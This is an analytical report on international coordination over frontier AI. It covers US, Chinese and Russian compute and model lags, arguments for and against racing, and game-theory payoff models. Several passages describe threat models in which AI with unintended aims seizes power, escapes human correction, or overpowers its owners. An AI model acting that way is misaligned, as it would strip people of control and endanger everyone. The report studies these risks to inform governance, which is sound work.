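# International Coordination on AI Development and the Risk of Racing by China and Russia

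## What there is to coordinate, and where the United States, China and Russia stand

International coordination on AI development covers states informing one another about advanced AI, agreeing to forgo certain uses of it, or agreeing to hold back its development. Governments have a reason to coordinate because some of the harms people fear from AI would cross borders. Criminals in one country could use a model to break into hospital computers in another. A graver and more speculative fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Such a system could harm people in countries that had no part in building it.

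The usual objection to restraint is that a state that restrains itself only gives the lead to a rival that does not. In Washington, that rival is usually China and less often Russia, while in Beijing and Moscow it is the United States. Many who accept this objection favour racing, which means accepting more risk to develop AI as fast as possible and be ahead of a rival.

The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single such system can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Because more capable systems appear every few months, the parties to any agreement have to decide whether the agreement covers the best systems of the day or everything above some fixed level.

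### Compute, and why chips are the easiest input to count

Building a frontier model takes skilled researchers, data, good algorithms and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems). During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model also takes compute, and the amount needed grows as more people use it.

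An algorithm can leave a country in an email or in a researcher's head, and data costs almost nothing to copy. Chips are bulky and expensive by comparison. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Very few factories can make one, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) names one Taiwanese company, TSMC, as the maker of almost every leading AI chip. Sales therefore leave traces in company accounts and customs records, which Epoch AI uses to build its estimates.

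AI computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. Stanford HAI estimates that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and that the total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An inspector who knows where the chips are would not know from that alone what runs on them.

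### Four levels of coordination

Proposals for coordination differ mainly in how much they ask of a state, and four levels cover most of them.

Sharing information about incidents is the least demanding form of coordination. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that the United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer without step-by-step instructions) breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

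A ban on particular uses of AI requires countries to give something up, though it may be something none of them much wanted. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in a statement rather than a treaty, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gave up little so long as neither planned to let a machine make that decision, and both remained free to develop AI for everything else.

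Common safety standards require developers to run tests and take precautions with models that are otherwise lawful to build. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, voluntarily promised to publish the thresholds at which they would judge a model's risks intolerable. A standard agreed between states would instead bind all developers under their jurisdiction. Testing takes time and money, but if the burden is roughly equal for all developers, it need not change who is ahead.

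Limits on development itself are the most demanding level of coordination. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) gives the example of an agreement between the NATO states and China to cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI. He points out that such a cap would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would still improve models. A pause would be stricter, because it would halt work on making frontier AI more capable while allowing safety research to continue.

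This level is so hard because a state has to give up a possible advantage without knowing how large it is. More capable AI might bring a modest gain in productivity or a decisive one in cyber operations, weapons design and AI research. A government that keeps to the limit while its rival secretly breaks it could fall behind in all of these. It will therefore want far more verification (ways for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement) than a telephone line for incidents requires. Under a cap, the leader also gives up part of a lead it has paid for, while the follower may suspect that the cap exists to keep it in second place.

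States will also want to be able to leave an agreement. Finke expects governments' views of the risks and benefits of AI to change faster than their views in most other fields of policy, so states would be more likely to violate an agreement that they had no plausible way to leave. In his scenario, the signatories have no technical means of switching off one another's AI development, and the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation, which is a weak restraint if the gains from violation look large.

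### Superintelligence and "super intelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No developer has demonstrated such a system, and people disagree about whether and when one will exist. Some proposals to limit AI development are meant to prevent superintelligence, or to delay it until somebody knows how to control it.

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", in two words and often shortened to SI, for AI in general. VOA follows this usage, explaining that super intelligence is "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence or AI". In the same article, it calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an "SI platform" and the firms that build ordinary chatbots "SI companies". The official American name for the talks with China, the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue,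 also uses the term this way and refers to talks about AI, including systems already in use. The name does not show that the two governments think superintelligence in the researchers' sense is close, or that they have agreed to limit it.

### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure China's distance from the frontier by counting the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the first American model to score as high on the same tests. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

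One case from Epoch AI's data shows how rough the method is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it scored 144.6. The American company OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April that year, scored 146.8, which puts DeepSeek's model at least seven and a half months behind. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the true lag for that model could be much shorter or longer.

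Other estimates use different measures. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4, a later model, lagged by about eight months. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cyber operations. Two of the nine were not public, so a developer could not have trained a model on the answers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. The lowest estimate, four months, comes from Epoch AI and covers the period since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so anyone with enough compute can run or modify it. Because Chinese companies publish most of their best models, the four-month figure can be mistaken for China's lag, but the open-weight category also includes American models.

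Some comparisons show hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had beaten the best models of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic at building the visible parts of websites. The ranking came from Arena, a service that asks users which of two answers they prefer. A few months earlier, Stanford's AI Index had put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small gap in scores can still take months to close, and users' preferences are a poor measure of the skills that worry defence ministries.

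Joint testing by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, however, found a large gap between Kimi K3 and frontier US models in offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas it gave other models more tests.

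Most estimates of the general Chinese lag thus fall between six and eight months. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves at least as much weight as the lower figures because it rests partly on unpublished tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. None of these figures measures how fast China would move alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag, now six to seven months, would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American work.

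### Who has the compute

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in compute than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI in October 2026. An older Epoch AI count put China's share of the performance of large chip clusters at 15% in May 2025. The two figures do not show that China's share fell, because the first tracks chip deliveries and the second adds up known installations. Chinese installations are also hard to see from outside, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on them as a lower bound.

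Epoch AI's split puts the American stock of compute at about seven times China's, while 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of roughly 16. These estimates differ too much to safely say more than that the United States has several times as much compute as China.

China is short of AI chips for legal and technical reasons. American export controls, laws that restrict the sale of chips, chip-making equipment or software to named countries, limit what Chinese firms may buy from Nvidia. Chinese replacements are scarce, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The obstacles are the processors themselves and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside them. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte,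 or about 100 times as much computing in total.

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad also fill part of the gap. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Chinese firms can also rent chips in data centres abroad. American rules generally permitted this at the time of the estimate, though Ahmed reports tighter rules since. A count of hardware inside China leaves out these rented chips, so the 10% understates what Chinese developers can use.

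### Russia

Russia's best-known models are GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT Pro 5.1, from the internet company Yandex. 虎嗅网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on Russian AI, relies on Yandex's own tests on Russian-language tasks as evidence for its model. There appears to be no independent measurement of Russia's lag comparable to those for China. Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reports that Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that China was about as far behind the United States. That would put Russia about a year behind the frontier, though Gref's bank sells one of the Russian models.

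CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026) reported in March that the IT group T1 had counted the equivalent of more than 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, in commercial data centres in Russia and about 8,000 on companies' own premises. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100 in training, so the total is some 6,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.04% of Stanford HAI's world figure. The count may omit military or security-service machines, but these would have to outnumber the civilian ones many times over to bring Russia's share to even 1%.

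Russia cannot make up the difference at home. Its factories mass-produce chips only at the 90 to 180 nanometre scale, according to 虎嗅网, which is decades behind TSMC. CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026) reports that customers in Russia spent about 60 billion roubles on AI servers in 2025, and cites an executive at the software group Astra who said that all servers assembled in the country run on foreign processors. With so little compute, a lag of only a year is hard to believe unless Russian developers build heavily on others' models. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) summarises the view of Bloomberg's analysts, who see Russia relying increasingly on Chinese and Western open-weight models and think it unlikely to build frontier models of its own.

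| | United States | China | Russia | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, YandexGPT Pro 5.1 | Ahmed, November 2026; for Russia 虎嗅网, August 2026 |
| Lag behind the best US models | None | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14); 8 months for DeepSeek V4 | About 12 months, by Gref's claim; no independent measurement | Epoch AI, index of many tests; CAISI, nine benchmarks; Компьютерра, September 2026 |
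| Share of world AI compute | 72% | About 10% | About 0.04%, a rough conversion of T1's count | Epoch AI, chips delivered since 2022; CNews, March 2026 |
| Access to advanced chips | Largely free, but dependent on TSMC in Taiwan | Restricted by export controls; some domestic, smuggled and rented supply | Restricted by sanctions; no advanced production at home | Stanford HAI; Epoch AI; Charter97 |

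China's short lag behind the United States may matter more for limits on development than the large difference in compute. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argued after the September summit that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports that he thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. If China had no hope of catching up, it might settle for a cap on the United States, and if the United States led by years, it could slow down without losing its lead. Because the lag is only six to eight months, both governments can still believe the outcome is undecided.

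## The argument that authoritarian states will build advanced AI whatever is agreed

A lead of six to eight months is short enough to lose by waiting, and many American officials and executives conclude that their country cannot afford to wait. Written out as premises, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. China can build AI far more powerful than today's, and perhaps Russia can too.
2. Their governments will build it, or let their companies build it, whatever they have agreed with other states.
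3. The first state to control such AI will gain a decisive advantage, enough to dominate all the others.
4. A dictatorship with that advantage would make its rule permanent and extend it abroad.
5. Democracies can prevent this only by getting there first.
6. The danger they avert by racing is greater than the danger they add.

Conclusion: the United States and its allies should race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument from four assumptions that match the first four premises. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work, but add that states could also race for any AI powerful enough to let one of them dominate the rest. A government could accept all four assumptions and still decline to race, because it might have a safer way to hold its rival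 back or might think haste more dangerous than losing. The argument therefore needs two more premises, that only racing will hold the rival back and that haste is less dangerous than losing.

### What "whatever is agreed" can mean

People who say that China will build advanced AI whatever is agreed may expect it to refuse an agreement, to sign one and cheat, or to comply only while doing so serves its interests. Others think China winning the race would be so bad that the likelihood of it hardly matters. Rebutting one of these claims may not rebut the others.

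The least risky way to test the claim that China will not sign is to make an offer. Washington could propose a limit that takes effect only once China accepts it, so if China refused, neither side would have slowed down. The two governments' agreement on an incident channel in September 2026 shows that China will sign something, but the channel does not require either side to give up any capability.

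If China signed an agreement and then cheated, the problem would be harder, because Washington would already have slowed down by the time it learned of the violation. The danger depends on how much work China could hide, and for how long. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suspect that advocates of racing assume verification would have to be extremely reliable. They disagree, because a state that fears a race has a strong reason to comply as long as it thinks the other side is probably complying too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a government that simply wants to win, which would cheat whenever it expected to get away with it.

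Inspections would do little to stop China from complying with an agreement while it is behind and withdrawing once it is ahead. It could observe a cap on training compute while improving its chips, power supply and algorithms, which such a cap does not restrict, and then give notice. In that case, the terms for withdrawal would matter more than the quality of the inspections. The United States might also withdraw, and as long as it has several times as much compute as China, it could take advantage of leaving faster.

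The version about stakes holds that even if China would probably keep its promises, a small chance that it would break them and win could outweigh all the risks of haste if its victory meant permanent dictatorship. Evidence about China's conduct does little to rebut this claim, because no evidence will reduce that chance to zero. But the loss of control over a superintelligence could also be permanent, so anyone who lets a small chance of lasting tyranny settle the question has to give the same weight to a small chance of that catastrophe.

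### Who makes the argument

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay of June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). He did not rule out an agreement with China, however. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he wanted Washington to build up a "healthy lead", use part of it for safety work and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. China would join late and as the weaker party, which would also make it harder for China to stay in the regime only until it took the lead.

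Official bodies in Washington had issued warnings earlier. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The 2021 recommendations would strengthen the United States against China under many forecasts about AI, but a crash programme makes sense mainly if AGI is close and the first to have it gains a great deal.

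The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called victory imperative for the United States and its allies. But David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's, Transformer reports, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Neither view depends on the first country to build advanced AI gaining a decisive advantage. It is hard to see why anyone should accept a greater risk of catastrophe for market share, since a country that loses a market can win it back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count such competition as a race at all, because it has no finish line.

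Trump's statements of September 2026 come closer to the winner-takes-all argument. Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there. He evidently sees some value in agreements with Beijing, since his government agreed to the incident channel that same month, but the channel does not limit American AI development.

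Fewer proponents of this argument name Russia than China. One who names both is Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces. He has argued that either America owns AI or its adversaries China and Russia do. He treats the two as a single rival, although Russia has almost none of the world's AI compute and is unlikely to build frontier models by itself.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants both a democratic lead and a slower pace. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Authoritarian states could then share in the economic benefits if they became democracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation.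 The two positions are consistent if a lead gives democracies time to be cautious, as Aschenbrenner had argued. If China uses that time to catch up, a government that follows Amodei will have to choose between keeping the lead and slowing down.

### The same argument from Beijing

People in Beijing make the same argument about the United States, saying that it is racing alone and using export controls to contain China. Much of their evidence comes from American sources. Transformer itself describes the Biden administration's chip restrictions as a containment strategy, and it cites Axios reporters who heard from Biden's senior officials that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. The Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In his 2024 essay, Amodei looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the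 Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such language gives the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to fear for their security.

A Chinese official could raise the same four possibilities about the United States. Washington might refuse to sign, or sign and run a secret programme. It might observe a cap until one of its companies made a breakthrough, or use its victory to make American dominance permanent.

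*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an analysis by the consultancy Rhodium Group, describes how the two arguments reinforce each other. Washington tightens its controls to protect its lead, and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, potentially over Taiwan. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes others less safe and prompts them to respond, even if neither government wants a race.

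Beijing has its own interests in telling the story this way. Looser export controls would help its companies, and a lagging country gains if the leader slows down. American policy has also been less consistent than the charge of containment implies. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. Still, Beijing can point to existing restrictions, whereas the American argument is largely a forecast of what China would do under an agreement that nobody has yet offered it.

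### Whether racing follows

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a poor choice even if China were trying to reach superintelligence first and the winner would dominate the world, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. An AI with aims that nobody intended could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient AI to do so. A rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat. Rapid disruption could wear societies down until they collapse, and competition could lead people to hand one decision after another to AI until they no longer govern themselves. Teaching AI to do what its developers intend directly addresses only the first of these dangers, so the winner of the race could still face the rest.

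One serious reply from supporters of speed is that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and such models may soon do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. This assumes that safety research does not speed up too. If AI assistants also doubled researchers' output, researchers could do as much work on each generation as before.

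Their other answer is harder to rebut. Much safety research consists of tests that show whether a model is dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Legislation and treaties also take time, and AI can do little to speed them up. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public scrutiny harder.

Katzke and Futerman use the argument's own premises to dispute it. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have reason to strike the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not spy on the American project, and if it could, it would be able to copy the work and keep up.

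The same premise makes a loss of control more dangerous, since a system that could overpower every foreign army could overpower its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman think it also makes such a loss more likely. To give one state a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave little time for the people trying to control it. The few people in charge of such a system could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the American democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

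Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war, and they think a race would raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning violent. Katzke and Futerman's argument about preventive war requires leaders who firmly believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A half-convinced government might fund its own programme without going to war to stop someone else's, so a race might never lead to an attack.

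Rendall and colleagues point out that a country that races can also lose. A lead of a few months does not guarantee that the United States would win, and some of what it gains by hurrying may pass to its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third of five security levels. A company at the fifth could withstand the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state. China could close much of the gap by stealing a model, if it had the chips and the skill to use it.

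Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a narrow lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals. Superintelligence might let a state dominate a rival that has only today's AI, but not one that is a single step behind. In their illustration, a state might need AI of level 30 while its competitor is still at level 15. If they are right, the case for racing is weaker, because the United States would gain less from a narrow victory and lose less from a narrow defeat. They concede that a small lead could grow into a large one if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, but add that this is also when control of the AI would be hardest to keep.

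Rendall and colleagues apply several of these doubts to Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead". His plan requires China not to start a preventive war while the United States pulls ahead. The United States must then be able to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or to disarm it with tolerable losses. It must also want such a regime once it has won, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. The plan could still work under a different administration, but it gives the government a strong motive to hurry and then relies on that same government to slow down at the decisive moment.

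### When a government would race anyway

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government might do it. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it. The leaders also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad, whether China loses control or gains a decisive advantage. A government that cares above all about national survival will prefer the 10% risk, even though it also endangers everyone else's lives.

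The result depends heavily on the figures. An agreement that brought the estimated chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision. The decision would also reverse if China were sure to keep control of what it built and human extinction were judged more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance. Nobody can measure the 10% with any confidence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be very confident either that AI's pursuit of power poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none.

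Some of the best-known advocates of American leadership in AI oppose a race to build superintelligence, the most dangerous kind. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission, and Alexandr Wang, who bought a full-page advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War", later wrote a paper with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival, and they compared the outcome to Russian roulette on a global scale. They proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried.

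Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the premise that only racing will work with two alternatives, deterrence and an agreement between states. They worry that deterrence could escalate into war, and they expect it to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. The agreement would include verification and penalties strong enough to make cheating unattractive. They acknowledge that they do not assess how likely states are to reach such an agreement. This leaves a large gap, because the argument for racing starts from the claim that no agreement would hold.

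They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what happens, which is what the strictest form of the argument for racing assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no state is certain to race, and that a state which holds back makes its opponent less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman rely on a similar idea when they compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

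The disagreement is therefore largely about whether American actions can change what China does. There is some reason to think they can. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double if its developers could not follow closely behind American work, which implies that an American slowdown would slow China too, even without China's consent. But it would not stop China, and Chinese developers would keep making progress while American ones paused.

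### Who gains from the story of a race

Other critics ask where the belief in a race came from rather than dispute the argument's logic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, co-wrote *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which examined how talk of a race, as well as an actual one, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. He later concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke found no sign of a large Chinese state project to build AGI and argued that the real race is between American companies.

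In research from April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors then traced how American technology companies had used the story. Transformer bases its account on this research. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests on powerful models before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked China in support of every policy the company wanted. Shortly after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues more generally that the arms-race framing wins American AI firms the patronage of their government.

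Companies that profit from a warning may still be right, so the sensible response is to look for evidence that does not depend on their word. Some claims have little such support. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. By contrast, Epoch AI and others have measured China's short lag behind American models, so that claim does not depend on the companies' word. *Analysing the US-China AI cold war narrative*, an academic review, includes the charge that the cold war framing exaggerates China's capabilities, but describes the comparison between the two countries as highly debatable.

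The companies' interests also differ. Nvidia opposes export controls and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls. Both appeal to competition with China, so a single commercial motive cannot explain the story. The critics also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which under that earlier name also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy.

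The words "almost entirely" also go too far. American fears began with a Chinese document, the State Council's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. More importantly, the case for racing requires only that Chinese companies carry on while American ones stop, not that China race to build AGI. A government that thinks AGI is far off may see no reason to stop its companies from working on it, though it may also see little to lose in promising not to build it.

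Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors fear that the story could bring about the race it describes, because China will prepare to compete if it hears Washington promise to win. They support this with a telling anecdote from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, where a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Yet by the critics' own account, China is still not racing to AGI after almost a decade in which American companies and officials have talked of a race. Talk alone therefore looks like a weak cause. Chip controls and American spending on AI give Beijing more concrete reasons to change course, and both have expanded greatly since 2022.

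## How payoffs decide between racing and restraint

Chip controls and spending on AI can push a government toward racing by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent these expectations. In the simplest version, two states each decide once whether to race or show restraint, without knowing the other's decision. Each state faces four possible outcomes: both show restraint, both race, only it races, or only its rival races.

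Each outcome has a payoff, a number showing how much a state values it, and the order of the four payoffs determines the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state likes racing alone best, then shared restraint, then a race between both, and restraining alone least. Racing is the better choice whatever its rival does, so two such states will both race, even though both would prefer shared restraint. If a state likes shared restraint better than racing alone, with the rest of the order unchanged, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A state in a stag hunt wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Shared restraint and a race are then both equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

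### A worked example

Suppose a government values leading alone in AI at 1, shared restraint at 0.6, a rival's lead at 0.1 and a catastrophe at 0. If both states race, each has an even chance of leading, so a race is worth 0.55, the average of 1 and 0.1. The government then multiplies each value by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. It puts the probability of catastrophe under shared restraint at 0.05, since existing AI would remain in use. All these figures are invented. The table shows the payoffs under two estimates of the risk from racing.

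| Outcome for the state | Calculation | Low estimate: risk 0.10 if one races, 0.15 if both do | High estimate: risk 0.45 if one races, 0.50 if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − risk) × 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Both restrain | 0.95 × 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Both race | (1 − risk) × 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| It restrains alone | (1 − risk) × 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma under the low estimate. Under the high estimate, racing alone is worth slightly less than shared restraint, so the game is a stag hunt.

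If p is the probability of catastrophe when one state races alone, racing alone is worth 1 − p, while shared restraint is worth 0.57. The threshold between the two games is therefore p = 0.43, above which restraint is the better answer to restraint. This threshold does not depend on the value of a rival's lead, because the rival leads in neither outcome. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model to reach the same conclusion, that losing, however bad, cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

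Fear of losing also raises the level of trust that restraint requires. At the high estimate, a state that restrains itself gains only 0.02 if its rival does the same, but loses 0.22 if its rival races. It should restrain itself only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival will too. If the two risks were 0.70 and 0.75, it would need to be only 28% sure. Katzke and Futerman call the pursuit of superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but in this example a state just above the threshold needs more trust than rivals usually have.

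When the risk is very high, a state does better to restrain itself even if its rival races, so its choice no longer depends on trust. If the risk is always 0.05 higher when both states race than when only one does, this happens once the risk from one state racing exceeds about 0.94. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern among competing firms that can change their speed at any time. The firms race at low risk and hold back at high risk, and in between either outcome can last.

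### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 0.43 is high largely because the example makes a catastrophe only one and a half times as bad as leading alone is good. Compared with shared restraint, the catastrophe is a loss of 0.6 and leading alone is a gain of 0.4. The LessWrong post suggests that a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, which lowers the threshold to 10%. At 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%. But the post assumes that restraint carries no risk. With the example's risk of 0.05, the ninefold ratio gives a threshold of about 15%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, so the game could be of either kind under their estimates. A reader of the post added that leaders may value winning for personal reasons, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old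 age.

Restraint also has to make the world noticeably safer. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.40 even when both states showed restraint, shared restraint would be worth only 0.36, and the threshold would rise to 0.64. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of competing firms, has a similar result for dangers that persist after development stops. A severe risk that does not grow cannot stop the race, because firms already facing it have little left to lose. People who warn that existing AI will probably lead to disaster may therefore weaken the case for a pause, unless they can show that a pause would reduce the danger.

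### When two governments disagree about the risk

Suppose one state believes the low estimate, the other believes the high one, and each knows what the other believes. The optimistic state races because it expects to do better that way whatever the other state does. The worried state expects this, so it compares a payoff of 0.28 for racing with 0.06 for restraining alone. It races too, although it thinks the race has an even chance of ending in catastrophe.

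Both states would still prefer shared restraint, which even the optimist values at 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the race. But the optimist could get 0.90 by cheating on an agreement, so the worried state would need strong verification and penalties before it signed, or it could try to persuade the optimist that the risk is above 0.43. Evidence about the danger could partly replace enforcement if the optimist trusts a rival with an obvious interest in slowing it down.

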